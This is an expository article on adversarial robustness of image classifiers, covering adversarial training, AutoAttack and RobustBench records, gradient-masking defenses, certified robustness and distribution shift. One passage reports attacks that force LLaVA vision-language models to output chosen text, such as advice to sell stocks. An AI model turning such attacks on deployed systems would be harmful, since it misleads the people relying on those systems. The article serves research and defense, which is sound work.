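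A larger $\beta$ can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness, even though it is meant to trade one for the other. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied $\beta$ for a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them with the design used in language models. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$ and then fell slightly. Earlier work had found $\beta = 5$ to be best for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that dominate the CIFAR-10 records.

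Adversarial training can also go on too long. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a small network's robust accuracy on test images rose sharply when the weight updates became smaller at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), then fell as training continued. This is one reason the record-holding networks are trained on millions of computer-generated images. A network trained on each image only once has little chance to memorise it.

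### How AutoAttack tests a network

A weak attack makes any defence look good, and researchers who choose their own attacks can choose weak ones without meaning to. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, removes most of the choice. It has fixed settings and checks automatically whether its attacks have converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses the suite, lists its four attacks:

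- Auto-PGD with the usual training loss. This is PGD with a step size that starts large and shrinks when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a different loss. The usual loss has almost no slope when a network is very confident, which can stall an attack. The replacement, the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between class scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by 100 changes nothing.
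- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The combination is somewhat stronger than a single good attack. Bartoldson and colleagues note that robust accuracy tends to be about 1 point higher when measured with 40 steps of PGD. A separately designed attack in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* only matched AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which is some evidence that better attacks would find few additional failures in ordinary adversarially trained networks.

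The suite is much less reliable for unusual networks, because it cannot adapt to a particular defence. RobustBench accepts this limitation on the grounds that adaptive attacks take too long and nobody can standardise them. Instead it restricts which models may enter, such as by excluding classifiers whose input gradients are zero. It also publishes a second column, "best known robust accuracy", for cases where someone has found a stronger attack.

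AutoAttack is too strong to be useful for comparing undefended networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, and used weaker attacks to distinguish them. The paper also repeats a 2021 criticism that detectors can easily spot AutoAttack's changes to images. This matters to anyone protecting a real system, but the network's answers are still wrong.

### The CIFAR-10 record

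The best model of each period is the one with the highest "best known robust accuracy" on the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. The attack budget is 8/255 throughout.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Photographs from outside CIFAR-10 |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Photographs from outside CIFAR-10 |
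| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Photographs from outside CIFAR-10 |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

The first row shows the network by Mądry and colleagues, and the last shows the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 entries and by 8 in the four years after that. Extra images account for a good part of the rise. In 2020 one team entered the same architecture twice, and it scored 65.87% when trained with additional photographs and 57.14% without.

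Bunzel's VanillaBench ranks a different model first, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. That model is the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues with MeanSparse added, which flattens small variations in the network's internal values. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column, but the ranking reverses in the "best known" column, whose results come from an attack that replaces the flattening step with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. According to RobustBench, the ranking also reversed on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

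| Network that received MeanSparse | Best known figure without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 record | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 record | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappears and the network ends up slightly worse than before. The addition seems to have made the standard attacks less effective without making the network more robust.

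Bunzel's catalogue includes no models newer than 2024, but there are newer results. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer to 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and to 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Both robust figures are higher than the best known ones on the leaderboard, which did not list this network in April 2026. The network has no component designed to flatten or hide anything, so there is less reason than with MeanSparse to expect an adapted attack to undo the gain. A larger network alone gave 72.17% and longer training alone gave 72.52%, and the rest of the gain came from combining them.

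Other recent work has mostly improved small networks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a plug-in that raises a small CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by about 5 points. The plug-in modestly lowers clean accuracy, and the result does not set a new record.

### Larger pictures, and models that also use text

Adversarial training takes so much computation that it was long limited to small networks and small images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation with a two-stage schedule called AdvXL. The network first trains on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with one-step attacks, and then much more briefly on images of 224 by 224, with three-step attacks. In trials on a smaller network, shrinking the images saved three quarters of the computation and lowered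 robust accuracy by 2 points. Leaving out the second stage lowered it by 13 points.

The savings made it possible to train a billion-parameter network on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, which does not include this network, reached 62.12%. The two results are not directly comparable, because nearly all the models in Bunzel's ImageNet list were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

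CLIP matches images with text. It can classify pictures "zero-shot", meaning without training on labelled examples for that test, by picking the class whose written description fits best. The earlier defences TeCoA and FARE took a finished CLIP model and briefly trained it further on attacked ImageNet pictures.

 

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead attacked the images from the start of CLIP's training. Their model, ΔCLIP, learned to match the altered web images with the right captions. The robust figures below use 1,000 images per test and a budget of 4/255, with two Auto-PGD attacks rather than the whole AutoAttack suite.

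| Model | ImageNet, clean / robust | Car models, clean / robust | Satellite images, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

The brief methods protect ImageNet pictures fairly well and other pictures badly, which suggests that the networks overfit to ImageNet. ΔCLIP does far better on cars, but its results on satellite images show that its protection is uneven. ΔCLIP is also larger than the other robust models and was trained on different data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from attacking the images early. Similarly, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested other networks and found that image encoders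 with web-scale adversarial training kept more zero-shot robustness than encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. That comparison used a budget of only 1/255, as does much of the current work on fine-tuning CLIP, including the main tests in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026). Results at 1/255 look high beside results at 4/255, but we can infer little from them about robustness at the larger budget.

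The benefit extends to models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. On one standard set of questions, changes of 4/255 cut ordinary LLaVA's accuracy from 71.5% to 0.3%. Wang and colleagues built a version on ΔCLIP and again used attacked images when training it to answer questions. It scored 69.5% on clean images and 61.0% on attacked ones.

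They also tried to force exact outputs, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At a budget of 4/255, the attack worked every time on ordinary LLaVA and never on the adversarially trained versions. At 16/255, it worked in 65% of trials on the FARE version and in 3.3% (2 of 60) on the best ΔCLIP version. Some of the attack images used on the ΔCLIP versions at 16/255 contained visible fragments of the target sentence.

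### Would more computation be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why even CIFAR-10, a toy problem by current standards, remained unsolved. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. The whole project took 238 training runs. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. If the synthetic images were statistically perfect, their main formula would reduce to

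$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. (The exponents are fitted constants, unrelated to the step size and the TRADES weight above.) The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The formulas implied that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too big for the computation used to train it. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters and more training images scored 71.59%, compared with the larger network's 70.69%. A much larger run, on 500 million training samples, then set the record of 73.71%.

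The long-range prediction is gloomier, with robust accuracy leveling off near 90% even if the images are perfect. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record run took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

The estimated plateau is more reliable than the estimate of $10^{30}$ operations. Three differently designed fits gave broadly similar results, and the formula predicted the losses of runs on two generators that weren't used to fit it. But $10^{30}$ operations is billions of times more than any run used in the fit. Because the curve is nearly flat there, a slight error in the plateau's height would also change the compute needed to reach a given accuracy by a huge factor. The prediction also applies only to WideResNets trained with this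 method. Wu and colleagues' transformer has already outperformed the record WideResNet, and Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress depends more on better architectures and algorithms than on scale.

### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

A plateau below 100% could mean that some of the attacked test images have no right answer. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong to three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the unaltered versions and scored about 25 points higher.

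If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, which is close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would get 85.31%.

The often-quoted 10% is therefore a human error rate. The study used a stricter rule to decide which images the attacks had made invalid, meaning that they no longer fitted their label. An image stayed valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The others had become too ambiguous to classify. Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

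Three people is a very small sample, and all three were members of the research team who knew the study's purpose. The figures also imply that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of the 10% comes from blurry 32-by-32 pictures and not from the attack. But the estimate also overstates human accuracy by assuming a perfect score on the images they never saw. Nobody designed the changes to fool those three people, either. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau could easily be a coincidence.

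The evidence that some invalid images exist is much stronger than the evidence for how many there are. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw CIFAR-100 images altered within 8/255 and, given a short list of classes, agreed with the attacker's label. This was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely change images in ways that are meaningful to people. This happens mainly when the network under attack is robust, so the benchmark becomes less fair as networks improve. For the same reason, a list of invalid images made with one network does not apply exactly to another.

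Robust networks do not necessarily see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, with 60 participants and four robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture.

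Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made so that it and another network would label them differently, which is about chance. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with whichever label a person chooses. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

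The experiment cannot confirm or refute the 10% figure, because these pictures are not small alterations of photographs. It does show that a network can approach human performance when attacks change pixels by at most a few brightness steps, yet still draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without an ordinary network's score for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench catalogue. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy these models lose on average.

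| Test and budget | Models | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture | Against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The comparison with similar architectures is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. It is still rough, because for 94 of the models nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the score of a related architecture instead. On CIFAR-100 this makes a difference of 3.5 points.

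Averages over many years also overstate how much clean accuracy robust models lose now. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The CIFAR-10 record-holder, at 93.68%, is only about 2 points below the 95% to 96% that Bunzel gives for ordinary WideResNets. But it trained on 300 million synthetic images that the ordinary networks did not have. With the same data they might well have scored higher, so the true loss is probably more than 2 points.

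The work on non-robust features would predict some loss of clean accuracy, since a robust network has to give up faint patterns that help identify ordinary images. Combining two networks recovers part of that loss. MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry on the RobustBench CIFAR-100 leaderboard, blends the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate ordinary one. It has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, against 75.22% and 42.66% for the leader. Its clean accuracy is thus nearly 8 points higher and its robust accuracy less than 1 point lower, and the robust figure already comes from an adaptive attack.

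### Attacks that were not in the training

A network trained against one kind of change gains some protection against others. AdvXL was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but Wang and colleagues also tested it with ℓ2 attacks and with ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Their ℓ1 budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, a kind of change that was absent from training. AdvXL beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points on the ℓ2 test and 13 on the ℓ1 test. Singh, Croce and Hein found that protection carried over better to both kinds of attack when a network's first stage used convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture, instead of cutting it straight into patches.

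Training can also protect a model against larger image changes than those it was trained on. The LLaVA version that resisted nearly all forced outputs at 16/255 was trained on changes of at most 8/255. A related version, whose question-answering stage used only 4/255, produced the forced output in 20% of the same trials.

All of these are computed changes to pixel values. The evidence is much less encouraging for changes that occur naturally in photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared robust and ordinary CLIP models on naturally difficult images, across classification, segmentation and question answering, and found the robust models worse in most cases. In the tests in *Double Visual Defense*, CLIP scored 70.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary networks tend to get wrong. After brief adversarial training with FARE, the same model scored 23.7%.

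## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

Robust accuracy measured by attacking a network can fall when researchers find a better attack, as happened to the networks with MeanSparse. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer for a particular image. Researchers can produce such proofs for small networks, and weaker statistical ones for large networks. Training networks to be provable greatly reduces their accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these networks have a certified accuracy of about 35%, while the best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% under attack.

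### Proofs and failed attacks

Take an image $x$, and let the margin $m(x')$ of an altered image $x'$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at $x$ if the smallest margin within the budget is positive:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m(x') > 0.$$

An attacker searches for an altered image with a negative margin. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at $x$, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed such an image. A verifier is a program that computes a value that the smallest margin cannot fall below. If that value is positive, the network withstands every attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker uses.

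Fast verifiers are incomplete, meaning they can miss a proof that exists. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time, but the problem is NP-complete. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves the network robust. The true robust accuracy is at least this figure and at most the accuracy under attack, so some papers, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), report both.

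### Carrying an interval through a network

The cheapest verification method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and the budget is 0.1. Then $x_1$ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and $x_2$ anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The first layer has two units,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2),$$

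and the second layer computes the margin, $m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$. (The step that turns negative values into zero is called a ReLU, and most image networks use it or something similar.)

1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and at most 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4.
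3. The margin is lowest when $h_1$ is smallest and $h_2$ is largest, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The highest value is 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The lower bound is negative, so the method cannot certify this input, even though the network is robust here. Neither ReLU changes its input in these ranges, so the margin simplifies to $2x_2 - 0.5$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The method's bound is too loose because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated. It combines $h_1 = 0.8$, which requires $x_1 = 0.5$, with $h_2 = 0.4$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$, but $x_1$ cannot have both values at once.

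The error grows with depth. If the second layer also computes a sum and a difference, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, the two layers together double each input. Stacking copies of this pair gives the following ranges for the output corresponding to $x_1$.

| Layers | True range | Range from interval propagation | Width compared with the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 2 times |
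| 4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 4.0 | 3.5 times |
| 6 | 4.0 to 5.6 | 1.2 to 10.8 | 6 times |

Better verifiers bound each unit with a linear formula in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. In the two-layer example, $x_1$ then cancels and the bound is exact. Linear formulas become loose when a unit's range includes both positive and negative values, because the ReLU bends at zero. The strongest tools split such a unit into two cases, on and off, and bound each separately. This procedure, branch and bound, is complete, but each split can double the number of cases.

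### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Verifiers rarely succeed in a reasonable time on networks that have had only adversarial training. Engineers therefore train networks for provability by putting the bounds into the loss. A leading method, MTL-IBP, mixes the loss on an attacked image with the worst loss that interval propagation allows:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{interval}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}}.$$

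With $\alpha = 0$ this is adversarial training, and with $\alpha = 1$ the network learns only from the intervals. Oddly, the loosest bounds work best in training. De Palma says this is because they are smoother and more continuous than tighter ones, which helps gradient-based training. After training, engineers can switch to a stronger verifier.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Each is a seven-layer convolutional network. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

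| Test and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

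Even if every undecided image were robust, the first 8/255 network would have a robust accuracy of only 36.83%. The low figure therefore comes from the network, and a better verifier could hardly raise it. The verifier's limits matter more at 2/255. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the other network's between 66.04% and 72.62%, so we can't tell which is more robust.

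Engineers can also certify a network by bounding its Lipschitz constant, although De Palma notes that this works best against ℓ2 changes.

Progress in interval training has been slow at the larger CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new interval methods with the same automated search, using 300 trials per method on each test. At this budget, the methods performed about equally well, and plain interval training from 2018 still gave some of the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The newer methods were clearly better only at small budgets.

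Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. The individual proofs remain valid, but the published percentages overstate how many new images a verifier could certify.

### What the verification tools can handle

The 2026 competition compared 13 tools on problems ranging from aircraft collision avoidance to image recognition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344.

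The number of parameters is a poor guide to what these tools can do. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for the largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. But the problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and solving the easier ones shows little about ordinary attacks. In a better test, which allowed changes to the whole image, the same tool settled 80% of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The tool's makers had proposed these problems and had already removed the easiest.

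Transformers are much harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with about a billion in AdvXL's adversarially trained ImageNet network, and their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are about 60%. At a perturbation budget of just 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases. Verification also requires an exact statement of which input changes should not affect the answer, and nobody has one for changes that preserve a text's meaning.

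Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but this result may not be reliable. The organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's makers had removed most of the images on which known attacks could succeed, so an incorrect proof could go undetected. On other problems, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

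Verifiers are software and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one such penalty, including the winner, which had one. Many proofs also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round every result, and rounding alone can change the sign of a margin very close to zero. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

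Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$. For an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ most often gives to copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value. Engineers train $f$ on noisy images so that it can classify these copies correctly.

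To certify an image, they proceed as follows.

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it answers A.
3. From the count, compute a cautious lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of A. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. Take $p_B = 1 - p_A$ as an upper bound on the probability of any other class.
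5. If $p_A$ is above one half, return class A and the radius $R$ given below. Otherwise abstain.

The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change of ℓ2 length less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

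The proof uses the worst possible classifier $f$, given only that it classifies 90% of the noisy copies as A. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the noise to fall on A's side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by 0.64 puts it exactly on the boundary, where the vote is tied. Any shorter change leaves A with a majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

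If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 allows a change of only $0.64/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0115$ to each. The certificate therefore guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to about 3/255, well below the usual budget of 8/255.

Spread evenly over a larger image, the same ℓ2 radius allows a smaller change to each value. In the original 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Across an image's 150,528 values, that radius amounts to a change of about a third of one brightness step per value. Adding more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

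Smoothing has two further drawbacks. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, although predicting without a certificate needed only 100 noisy copies and took 0.15 seconds. The guarantee is also statistical, so with a 0.1% error rate, about ten of every 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates can give users false confidence. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, but the current answer may already be wrong. If an attacker moves a picture of a dog deep into the region that the network classifies as "cat", the certification procedure will return "cat" with a large radius. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the certified radius around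 the wrong answer to measure the strength of an attack. The problem doesn't show up in experiments because researchers count only correct answers, which they identify using true labels that users don't have.

Defenders of certification can reply that the guarantee works in both directions. Suppose the picture a user receives has a certified radius of 0.64, and an attacker could have changed it by at most 0.5. The original picture is then inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer. The user still doesn't know whether anyone altered the picture, but does know that no alteration changed the result. This reply is sound, but it holds only if the attacker's changes really are limited. The guarantee also doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes, which the networks certified at 8/255 make on more than 40% of test images.

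Real attackers can also choose a different kind of change. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate under one measure of distance may cover very little under another, as the conversion from 0.64 to 3/255 illustrates. Rotating a picture can take it outside any of these certified regions. Researchers can certify against several measures at once or design certificates for other changes, such as edits to a sequence, but each certificate covers only the changes its designers specified.

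Certificates may help attackers by showing them where a search for adversarial examples would fail. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This helps against attackers who can only submit inputs and see outputs, but an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates independently.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) raises a more basic limit. No classifier that accepts continuous inputs and gives at least two different answers can be robust everywhere. If an image of a cat changes gradually into an image of a dog, the answer must switch somewhere, and two images on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close. A certificate therefore applies to one input, and a high certified accuracy on a test set doesn't prove that the classifier will be robust on the next picture. One remedy is to certify each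 picture as it arrives. Another is to let the classifier abstain near its boundaries, so that no two nearby inputs receive conflicting answers.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. This objection is about how people present certificates, so clear labelling would meet much of it. A certificate could state the distance measure, the radius and the chance of error, and warn that the answer itself may be wrong. Their complaint that buyers cannot compare the methods is harder to answer. The verification competition does not cover smoothing or Lipschitz-based methods, and few papers compare how much computation the different approaches need.

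### Accepting a small chance of failure

Probabilistic robustness is a weaker goal. It is the probability that a network still answers correctly after a random change within the budget:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = P_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big].$$

Probabilistic robustness describes how the original network behaves under random noise and gives no worst-case guarantee. Randomised smoothing starts from the same behaviour but uses it to give a worst-case guarantee for a different classifier, which takes a vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

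The two goals can differ greatly. In the linear example of a ship and a truck, random noise would change the answer only if it shifted the score by almost 30 times the typical amount, which practically never happens. The image's probabilistic robustness is therefore essentially 100%, but an attacker limited to changes of the same size can get the ship classified as a truck every time.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved resistance to both attacks (worst-case robustness) and random changes (probabilistic robustness), and it even beat most methods designed for probabilistic robustness. Those methods kept more accuracy on clean inputs and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but they gave less protection against attacks.

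For a camera with a noisy sensor and no adversary, a low average failure rate may be all that an engineer needs. It is not security, because attackers can try again. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If a defense fails on 1% of independent tries, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a more than 99% chance in 500. If the failure rate is cut a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the attacker needs 10,000 tries for the same 63% chance, which is a small number for a computer program.

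The calculation assumes that tries are independent. If the network always fails on one picture in 100 and never on the rest, the attacker has to draw a new picture each time, because repeating one is useless. A limit on the number of tries would slow down an attacker who guesses at random, but it would do much less against one who has the network's weights, since following the gradient may produce a working attack before the first submission.

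## What do tests beyond ImageNet show?

Tests of distribution shift use photographs from other places, cameras or styles, whereas attack benchmarks and certificates deal with small, exactly defined changes. The best models have improved greatly on these tests of distribution shift, while their scores on ImageNet's own test are now almost the same. But networks of every kind still depend on the scene around an object. Researchers also dispute how much of the improvement comes from training sets so large that they contain pictures like those in the tests.

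### What a single test set hides

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which nearly all published ImageNet scores are based on. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes. The labeling problems arise partly because the original label usually reflects the search query that found a photograph rather than the most prominent object in it.

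EVA-02, the best model in the study, scored 91.3% with the original labels and 91.4% with the new ones, which accept any correct class. But the published subtotals imply that EVA-02 predicted the original label on at least 33% of the 4,150 images where the annotators replaced it. Part of its original score therefore came from repeating ImageNet's errors, unless the annotators were mistaken. They were not wildlife experts, and some classes are species of snake. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that did not learn from ImageNet's labels in the same way, scored 5 points higher with the new labels.

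EVA-02 scored 96.9% on single-label images where the old and new labels agree, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

A test set from the same source as the training set has the same gaps. Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu give an example in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (The Gradient, 2019). They ran a standard object detector on pictures of a computer-generated sofa from different viewpoints. The detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. If most photographs in a collection show sofas from the front, a test on that collection will not reveal this weakness.

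### Backgrounds and textures

A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual pictures but fails on others, such as recognising ships by blue water. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Such a network classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin instead of fur as an elephant, while people identified it as a cat.

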